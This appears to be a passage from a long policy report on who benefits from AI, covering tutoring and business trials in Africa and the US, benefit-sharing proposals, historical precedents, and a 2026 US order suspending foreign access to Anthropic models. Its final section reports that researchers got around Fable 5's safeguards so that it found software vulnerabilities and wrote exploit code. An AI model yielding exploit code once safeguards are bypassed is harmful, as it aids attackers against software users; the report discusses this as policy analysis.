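| 1 below average | −0.187 | −0.132 | 0.055 |
| Average | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 above average | 0.187 | 0.632 | 0.445 |

All three students gain from AI, but it widens the expected final gap between the strongest and the weakest from 0.374 to 0.764. Even without AI, the expected final gap is much smaller than the two standard deviations that separated them at the start, because earlier scores predict later ones only loosely.

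On the priority view, the outcome with AI is clearly better, because the weakest student gains and nobody loses. The benefit to her is less clear if all three students are competing for a few places in senior secondary school, since her rivals have gained more than she has.

The choice becomes harder if the school has only one tablet to spare. Giving it to the strongest student would produce eight times as much extra learning as giving it to the weakest. Giving it to the weakest would narrow the gap, but only from 0.374 to 0.319. A government that judged the programme by average scores would therefore have reason to favour the students already ahead.

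### Tutors that students rarely used

Google's trial made AI part of the lesson, whereas Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested what happens when a school provides an AI tutor and leaves students to ask it for help. Their trial covered two school years and 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who are behind in mathematics attend daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, these students practised on the website Khan Academy, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The other year groups continued with their usual mix of teaching and software without AI tutors.

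The students with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying the technology is ready for "a keen, engaged student", but most students don't use it that way.

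Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference in gains between stronger and weaker students, though their trial could have missed a moderate one. All the students were already behind in mathematics, so a small gain for all of them would slightly narrow the gap with classmates who did not need the sessions. A tool can therefore reduce inequality if schools give it mainly to students who are behind. The tool in this trial cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand.

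Students have made little use of other AI tutors too. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students used an AI tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the programme expected two half-hour sessions. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports better results for Goblins, a mathematics tutor in Arizona. Half of the 6,000 students with access solved at least two problems a week, and the tutor seemed to reach some who are often hard to engage, including students still learning English. Students could talk to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in Spanish if they preferred. Regular users scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students, but they were not assigned at random, so they may have been more motivated.

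*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial in which access to an AI assistant appears to have lowered students' grades. The trial covered 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their course websites. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant in comparisons between sections of the same course. They were 0.29 lower across all courses, though that result could more easily be chance. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

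These results are hard to believe as a measure of the assistant's effect. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it only once. If it harmed only its users, they would each have had to lose nearly two standard deviations to lower the average by 0.29 standard deviations. That is like falling from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Perhaps instructors taught differently once they had the assistant, or the 15 instructors who received it happened to be harsher graders. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors damage learning or that they harm disadvantaged students most.

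By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Instructors in that trial designed the AI help for their own classes. At the end of the term at Maryland, only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Letting instructors design the help may explain part of the difference, but neither trial compared the two approaches directly.

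AI can teach well once a student is talking to it. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

### Businesses and clinics in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI could help small business owners make open-ended business decisions. They recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023 and gave a random half of them a GPT-4 business adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp. They then surveyed all the entrepreneurs about their revenues and profits for several months.

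On average, the AI adviser made no clear difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than most before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it. Those who had been doing better may have gained over 15%, though that could be due to chance. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the difference in results seems to come from which advice they followed. Otis and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting a generic suggestion to cut prices, which can lose money, with a suggestion to rent out new gaming accessories, which suits a particular business.

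Even the weaker group was not especially disadvantaged by Kenyan standards. Nine in ten participants had at least started college, and more than a third already used ChatGPT every week. The trial therefore cannot show how the adviser would affect a market trader who left school at twelve.

Health care is a harder test of whether AI can reach poor people through someone else. Kenya has so few doctors that clinical officers with three years of training provide much of the primary care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of these officers at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without an AI system that checked their decisions. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The AI cost about four cents per patient.

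Officers with AI wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other officers' patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, though the data are also consistent with no benefit. Failures were rare in both groups, so even a trial of this size could miss a modest improvement.

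AI can improve a person's work without helping the people they serve. Barshay's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a randomised trial in which teachers' use of AI undermined learning and students felt less motivated. A survey of only teachers and clinicians would have missed this.

### Why AI narrows some gaps and widens others

Earlier evidence was more favourable to equality. In a well-known study of customer support workers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that novices gained most from an AI that suggested replies. Oreopoulos and Low cite a later trial in which human tutors received AI suggestions during lessons, and the least experienced improved most. The results from Kenya, Nigeria and Sierra Leone contradict the conclusion many people drew from this evidence, that AI would generally help the weakest most.

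Otis and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the kind of task. When a task is well defined, the AI's suggestions tend to be good or bad for everyone, so a novice who copies good ones will improve. A skilled worker already knows most of them and has less to gain. Running a business is more open-ended, and the AI gives a mix of good and bad suggestions.

Suppose half of an adviser's suggestions would raise profits by 10% and half would lower them by 10%. An owner who picks good suggestions eight times in ten gains 6% on average, while an owner who picks them three times in ten loses 4%. If every suggestion were good, both would gain 10%. Better models could therefore reduce this kind of inequality by giving less bad advice, and today's models are much better than the one that advised the Kenyan entrepreneurs.

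People can also lose out by ignoring good advice. At the Penda clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. They judged about 92% of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers followed it fully in only a fifth of cases. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. A more accurate model would do little for these patients unless officers also had the time, training and confidence to act on its advice.

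Whether AI does a task or teaches someone to do it also matters. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. A version that only guided students avoided this harm. But restricting access isn't always better. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a laboratory study in which university students who could consult an AI tutor at any time did better than those who had to study alone first.

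When AI does a task for people, it can close a gap between them, but the gap can reopen if they lose access. A novice who matches an expert only with AI help would lose more than the expert if the provider raised its prices or withdrew the service. AI that teaches people leaves them less dependent on it, but in Nigeria and Sierra Leone the stronger students learned more from it.

Human support helps mainly by getting people to use AI at all. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students in the AI classrooms completed the 12 hours Google had asked for, whereas voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. Google estimates that each hour improved learning by about 0.016 standard deviations. At that rate, a student who used the tutor for 15 hours would gain 0.24 standard deviations, and one who stopped after two hours would gain 0.03. If use is voluntary, differences in motivation can lead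 to differences in learning even when the tutor works equally well for everyone.

Teacher support does not guarantee equal gains. Teachers guided the sessions in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but stronger students still benefited more. To narrow the gap, teachers would probably have to spend more of their time with students who were stuck, or give them extra sessions.

### What short trials cannot show

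Gains over a few weeks may not predict gains over a whole school year. De Simone and colleagues predicted that a full year of their Nigerian programme would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, assuming that extra sessions would keep helping. In Tennessee, where the trial ran for two years, a full year of active participation produced a gain of about 0.14 standard deviations. The two programmes differ in many ways, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust the Nigerian prediction. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether better scores led to better jobs.

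The trials also cannot show which gains would disappear once everyone had the same help. The 322 Kenyan businesses with an AI adviser were spread across the country, so most of their competitors did not have one. Marketing advice might be worth little if every café on the street had it. Advice on crop pests could still help every farmer, although prices might fall if they all grew more. A classroom trial cannot show what would happen to wages if AI did most of the work those students were preparing for.

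The trials provide even less evidence about political power. In Sierra Leone, teachers chose how to use Gemini in their lessons, but Google controlled the model and replaced it with a newer version during the trial. The new version was probably better, but no teacher or student made that decision. Teachers asked the researchers to extend the tutor to other classes, and one described telling students who had been left out to be patient. Test scores don't measure who controls the model. They would have been the same if the education ministry had owned it, or if Google had planned to withdraw it the following week. Researchers could run a randomised trial in which some schools choose their own AI tools, but they cannot randomly assign control of frontier models to countries to study the effect on their governments.

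## Proposals for sharing the gains, and how earlier schemes fared

The schools in Sierra Leone had an AI tutor because Google chose to supply one. Most proposals for benefit sharing aim to make such help larger and more dependable. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that those who control AI could share with those who do not: the means of building AI, such as chips and training for engineers; access to finished systems; and money.

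The main proposals also differ in who would pay, who would keep control, and what would happen if the provider withdrew.

| Proposal | What people would get | Who would pay | Who would control it | If the provider withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper access | Use of a company's AI | Companies, donors or richer customers | The company and its government | Use would stop at once |
| Published models | A copy of the model | The developer, then whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy, though the developer chooses what to publish | Copies would keep working but go out of date |
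| Public compute or a global AI fund | Computing power or grants | Governments and donors | The fund's board and the owners of the chips | Grants and cloud access would stop, but delivered chips would remain |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Advanced AI adapted to poorer countries | Member states, donors and companies | Its members, unless it rented its models | Access would continue only if it held its own models |
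| Windfall clause or trust | Money, after extreme profits | AI companies' shareholders | The company runs the AI and a trust spends the money | A court might enforce the contract |
| Wider shareholding | Profits and some votes | Investors who buy shares | Holders of the shares with most votes, under the host government | Investors could sue |

Some of these schemes might be unnecessary, because AI also spreads through ordinary trade. Dennis and colleagues note that by January 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT in all but seven UN member states. The seven included China, Iran and Venezuela, so access depended on politics as well as price.

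### What donors want in return

A donor might share AI to help poorer countries grow, or to help them build and regulate the technology. Dennis and colleagues add a less generous motive, gaining allies and customers. The United States, for example, might supply AI to win markets from China or to persuade other countries to enforce its controls on chip exports. So far it has not spent much on this. An American-led partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries, about one and a half cents per resident.

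A donor that expects something in return is more likely to pay, but also more likely to attach conditions. It might require the recipient country to use only cloud services from the donor's companies, or forbid it to develop a competing model. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a country that had planned around promised help could be worse off than before if the donor broke the promise.

Sharing could also be part of a safety treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a way to attract states not at the forefront of AI, alongside a rule that members restrict trade in AI products with countries that do not meet the treaty's standards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts two reasons for such sharing. One is that everyone bears some risk from AI and so should get some of the benefit. The other is that sharing is a deal,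 like the Nagoya Protocol, under which users of plants and other genetic resources pay the countries that supply them. Under a deal, the countries with most to offer get most, so a state that could build dangerous AI would have a much stronger bargaining position than Malawi, which could not.

### Cheaper access and published models

The simplest way to share AI is to charge poor people less for it. Netflix and Microsoft already set different prices in different countries, but in January 2025 no leading AI developer did, according to Dennis and colleagues. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan in India. Companies can offer only limited discounts, because customers in rich countries can disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could pay part of the cost instead, though they may do so mainly to help their own exporters. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US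 Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI.

Published models give users more independence from the companies that develop them. The UN and its partners recognise some open software and data as "digital public goods", which must meet standards for safety and usefulness to development. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system has yet received this status. This is partly because software is open when its code is public, whereas an AI model also depends on training data and parameters, and publishing all of them could help people misuse it. An open licence lets a clinic keep using a model if the company behind it withdraws, but the clinic still needs computers and engineers to run it.

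### Public compute and an international supplier

Governments could pay for the computers too. A group of states could pool money to build a shared data centre, as European countries did to build the physics laboratory CERN. The Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes governments that are already building their own cloud computing, datasets and models. But Dennis and colleagues point out that most public compute programmes are in rich countries, so they may widen the gap between countries while narrowing it within them.

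A donor could instead rent cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that the donor can adjust or withdraw this access as needs change, but for the recipient that is the main drawback. A country with the chips on its own territory would be safer from losing access, if it had the staff and electricity to use them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people whom the market serves badly. It could negotiate prices for many countries at once and pay for models that work in neglected languages. In a more ambitious version, it would hold some of the world's most capable AI. Countries would get access in return for accepting safety rules, and would have less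 to fear from falling behind in a race between great powers.

The ambitious version is harder to run safely. If the Collaborative gave its members copies of a powerful model, a member might misuse the model or let it leak. If it kept the model on its own computers, members would depend on the Collaborative instead of a company, which would still be an improvement if they could vote on how it was run. Ho and colleagues also doubt that access would do much good without education and infrastructure, which could be very expensive.

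Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours an international project with a monopoly on developing AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium that governments founded in 1964. One of the project's main aims would be to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. It would succeed only if the other members could in practice overrule that country, which would probably host the data centres.

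### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the payments a company would promise under a windfall clause follow a schedule like income tax brackets.

| Part of the company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | Portion given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A signatory whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away 0.209% of world output, or about a tenth of its profits. Nvidia's profits are currently about 0.2% of world output, so if it had signed, it would owe roughly $1.4 billion a year, or 17 cents per person worldwide.

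A company that makes this promise will probably never have to pay much, so O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early, before any of them expects to win. They think signing would help a company recruit idealistic researchers and make governments less likely to tax it heavily or seize it. That effect on governments is a reason for caution, because if a clause persuaded them to leave a company alone, the public would gain a payment but lose some of its power over the company.

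One precedent for sharing gains comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no say in the offer or the refusal.

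A company might also try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary or selling its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would write the contract to cover subsidiaries, and they point out that the price of any sale would count as profit. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, still considers the original clause "likely insufficient", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest their profits. A company that spent its revenue on training ever larger models could report little profit while becoming more powerful.

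OpenAI's history is another reason for doubt. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A contract with an independent trust would be harder to abandon, because the trust could sue.

Yelizarova is a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which wants to create a fund that belongs to all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute says everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. Yelizarova suggests starting with payments to the poorest communities and adding other sources of funding, such as taxes, shares in AI companies, and fees from firms that replace many of their workers. The trust would decide how to spend the money, but it would have no influence over the AI unless it also held voting shares.

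### Shares in AI companies

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), describes a model that would use shares to spread both profits and influence. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could invest in them. Foreign rivals could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, which might make them less determined to race. The host government could still block unsafe products, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he is not proposing it with great conviction.

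Bostrom compares this shareholding model with an AGI project owned by the US government. On his estimate, the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have none. This is a good argument against calling a national project the fair option, but people outside the US with no savings would own nothing in either case. Bostrom answers that charities and governments could buy shares for the poor.

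Votes could be distributed much less equally than profits. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If 1% of the shares were in the special class, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but founders and governments would have a strong interest in keeping the special shares for themselves.

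Several American politicians want the public to receive shares without buying them. Senator Bernie Sanders has a plan to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a national fund (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). President Trump has suggested giving the American public "pieces" of the companies (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI*). OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, which the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes as giving Americans an automatic stake. All of these plans would leave out the rest of the world. A government that held half the votes in every AI company would also be very powerful, so it would matter a great deal who appointed the national fund's managers.

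People who are given shares may not keep them. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova recounts that most people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. A global fund could forbid people to sell their shares, but a family with a sick child might reasonably prefer the money.

### Whether a shared prize slows a race

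Sharing might also make AI safer. If coming second means losing everything, each competitor has a reason to deploy its system before it has finished testing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this with two rivals who can each deploy AGI. V is what the technology is worth if it works, π is the probability that it is safe, and I is the cost of deploying first. D is what each rival loses in a catastrophe, and S is the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. The expected payoffs are:

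Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe would harm both rivals equally whoever causes it, so it cancels out when they compare the two payoffs. Going first is more attractive whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however severe the catastrophe would be.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival 500. If whoever deploys first gets all the gains and the technology is worth 50, deploying first has an expected payoff of −70 and coming second has one of −100. Both rivals would be better off if nobody deployed, but each will want to deploy first if it expects the other to deploy. If they decided together, they would deploy only if the technology was worth more than 262.5.

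| Share for whoever comes second | Value above which going first is more attractive |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 |
| 25% | 25 |
| 40% | 62.5 |
| 47.6% | 262.5 |
| 50% | No value is high enough |

If the rivals split the value equally, each gets half but only the first to deploy pays for deployment, so neither wants to go first. Giving the second rival a small share does little to slow the race. In this example, that share would have to be nearly half before the race slowed to the pace the two would choose together.

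The equal-split result depends on the strong assumptions that the rivals are identical, care only about average outcomes, and believe the winner will hand over half. But Tan also assumes that without sharing, the winner would dominate the loser completely, both militarily and economically, so nobody could force the winner to share. The prize must also be divisible. The United States and China could split profits, but it is hard to see how they would split military superiority. And if both waited for the other to bear the cost, they might delay a safe and very useful technology. Tan thinks this delay is acceptable because, unlike a catastrophe, it can be made up later.

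The model assumes that the race has begun and that a rival will deploy if you don't. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which players choose whether to cooperate before a race starts. In that model, a large enough catastrophe does make restraint stable. Which model fits better depends on whether each side can see what the other is doing and believe its promises.

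Tan presents a windfall clause as a way to share the prize. In the model, however, the share goes to the rival, while the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would benefit humanity in general. If the winner in the example above gave half of the prize to poor countries and nothing to the rival, the threshold would rise only from 12.5 to 25. A scheme to slow a race between the United States and China would therefore have to pay whichever country lost, and a scheme to reduce poverty would do little to slow the race.

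Dennis and colleagues note that rivals who share the technology itself could make a race worse, because a country that had been too far behind to compete might decide it now had a chance.

### HIV medicines

Combination treatment for HIV transformed the disease in rich countries from 1996, but it cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient each year. In 2002 only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking it. The World Health Organization promised in 2003 to get three million people in poorer countries onto treatment by the end of 2005. About 1.3 million were on treatment by then, and the number passed three million in 2007. By 2024 about 31.6 million of the roughly 40.8 million people with HIV worldwide were receiving treatment, and the standard combination cost less than $45 a year.

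Competition brought down the price of HIV drugs. At the time, India granted patents on ways of making medicines but not on the medicines themselves, so its companies could legally produce copies. In February 2001 one of them, Cipla, offered the charity Médecins Sans Frontières a year's treatment for $350 per patient. That November, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could override patents to protect public health. The original manufacturers lost control over who could make the drugs, and health ministries could change suppliers.

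The ministries still needed money, so donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the United States started its own, larger programme in 2003. When the US government froze foreign aid in January 2025, factories could still make the pills, but there was often no money to pay the nurses who handed them out. Clinics in several countries closed or sent patients away, although the government announced an exemption for life-saving treatment within days.

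HIV treatment needed both cheap copies of drugs and donors. The closest equivalent in AI would be an open-weight model together with a fund to pay for computers and staff, and the HIV experience is a reason to combine these two proposals instead of choosing between them. But chemists can work out how to copy a pill, whereas overriding a patent would not reveal a secret model. Health ministries would also need a steady supply of new models, because a ten-year-old model would be almost useless for most purposes, while a ten-year-old HIV drug still works about as well as it did. AI models could also be misused, for example to attack a power grid, a risk that HIV medicine does not carry.

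### COVAX

In 2020, the vaccine alliance Gavi, the World Health Organization and a research coalition launched COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. They planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Countries would receive doses at a similar pace until each had enough for 20% of its people.

COVAX had delivered fewer than a billion vaccine doses by the deadline. Rich countries had signed their own contracts with manufacturers and were ahead of it in the queue. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and India stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021 as its own epidemic grew. At the end of that year, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. COVAX eventually delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories before it closed in December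 2023, and Gavi credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths in the poorer ones.

COVAX had money and contracts, but manufacturers and the governments of the countries where they operated controlled the supply. Ho and colleagues name Gavi as a model for their Collaborative, which would be in the same position if it only bought access from AI companies. In a crisis, a host government could reserve scarce chips for its own hospitals or army. The Collaborative could protect itself by keeping copies of its models and running data centres in several countries, though this would cost far more than buying subscriptions.

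The comparison with vaccines is too pessimistic about supply, because each dose serves only one person, while millions of people can use the same AI model if there is enough compute. It is too optimistic about lasting access, because a provider can withdraw an AI model, unlike a vaccine that has already been injected.

### Civilian nuclear help

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it to bring electricity, medicine and better farming to the rest of the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return other countries promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament.

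The agency now helps about 150 countries. Its main fund for this has a target of roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country. Some projects have worked very well. Tsetse flies carry a deadly cattle disease, and on the Zanzibar island of Unguja the agency helped release millions of males sterilised by radiation. By 1997 the island had no tsetse flies left. Yet only about 30 countries generate nuclear power, and the agency did not get its own fuel bank until 2019, when it stored enough uranium in Kazakhstan to fill one large reactor.

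The suppliers still decide what to export, and the agency's inspectors check what recipients do with it. In 2007 the agency's board suspended 22 of its 55 aid projects in Iran because of concerns about the country's nuclear programme. The caution had some basis, since India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Dennis and colleagues mention the nuclear bargain as a model for exchanging access to AI for safety commitments. The history of that bargain suggests that recipients would accept strict conditions and get rather little in return. Inspections would also be harder than for uranium, which can be weighed. A country could copy an AI model without anyone noticing, so inspectors would probably have to count chips instead. It is fairly easy to help a country treat cancer with radiation without helping it build a bomb,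 but medical and weapons uses are much harder to separate in an AI that can design medicines.

### The deep seabed

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep seabed and its minerals should belong to everyone. The UN General Assembly declared the area "the common heritage of mankind" in 1970, and the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea set up an International Seabed Authority to manage it. A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value, one of which the Authority would reserve for poorer countries or for its own mining business. Mining companies also had to sell their technology to that business on fair terms.

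The United States refused to sign. A new agreement in 1994 removed the compulsory transfer of technology and weakened the Authority's mining business to satisfy the United States and other industrial countries, but the United States still did not join. By mid-2025 the Authority had issued about 30 contracts for exploration and none for commercial mining, so it had no mining profits to share. That April President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters, outside the Authority's system.

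This scheme gave poor countries more control than any of the others here, because every member has a vote in the Authority's assembly, but it has delivered the least. Deep-sea mining has been expensive and many governments oppose it for environmental reasons, so the scheme's record doesn't show that shared control prevents benefits. The record is more worrying for proposals like the windfall clause, which require agreement on rules before anyone gets rich, because industrial countries got the terms changed before any mine had opened.

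AI would be harder to treat as common heritage than the deep seabed, which nobody owned in 1967. Companies already own the leading models, so a global AI authority would have to take something from them or persuade them to sell. The seabed minerals will also still be there if negotiations last another 50 years, but a company could dominate AI long before then.

### Alaska's oil dividend

In 1976 Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund. Yelizarova puts the usual payment at $1,000 to $2,000. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but by 2025 that bought less than a third as much.

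Alaska's constitution protects the money invested in the fund, but politicians decide each year how large a dividend to pay. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a state budget deficit, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that he was entitled to do so. A global AI dividend would need firmer legal protection if people were to live on it.

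Alaska is the best precedent for the Windfall Trust because it has paid people directly for more than 40 years without requiring anything in return. It could do this because the state owns the land where most of the oil is, and companies can extract that oil only in Alaska. A global fund would own nothing until companies or governments gave it something, and an AI company can move much of its business abroad.

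Alaskans can also vote. Many were furious about the cut, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised much larger dividends. He did not deliver most of them, but every politician in the state has to take the issue seriously. If an American company or government halved a dividend that a farmer in Malawi depended on, she could not vote against anyone responsible.

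## Who has decided about access to AI in 2025 and 2026

AI users outside the United States had no more say than that farmer when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Companies decide who may use AI far more often than governments do, but no other recent decision cut off so many people from a leading model at once.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

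Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model underneath. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security flaws in software.

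On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models remained available.

Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. The table shows who could use each of the three models.

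| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Chosen partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Some US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | The public | Some US organisations | Chosen partners |

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese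 model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic concluded that attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, and the government has not published any of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers at this centre tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that the company had been unwilling to deal with the government's concerns and had lost its trust.

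The government still had a reason to worry that did not depend on those particular flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of safeguards. A trick that gets slightly past the safeguards might lead to one that gets a long way past them. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. An official who took this risk seriously could reasonably want to pause the model for a few days.

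It is harder to see why the pause should have depended on nationality. An American criminal could have used the same trick, and a hospital in Toronto was no more dangerous than one in Buffalo. The Commerce Department probably singled out foreigners because it was acting under an export law.

Anthropic restored public access to its models by changing them and making promises to the government. It trained an additional filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It promised the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments gave the government a larger part in future releases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed the company's commitments in the letter that lifted the controls, according to DW.

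### What the law allowed and who could object

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that no such review took place in this case.

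The department cited two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, so it does not explain why civilians in countries such as Denmark should lose access.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using an AI model counts as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's parameters. The government could reply that a rival can put millions of questions to a model and train a copy on the answers (distillation). The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the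 version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

An American customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. Such cases are difficult anyway, because Congress exempted export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the constitution.

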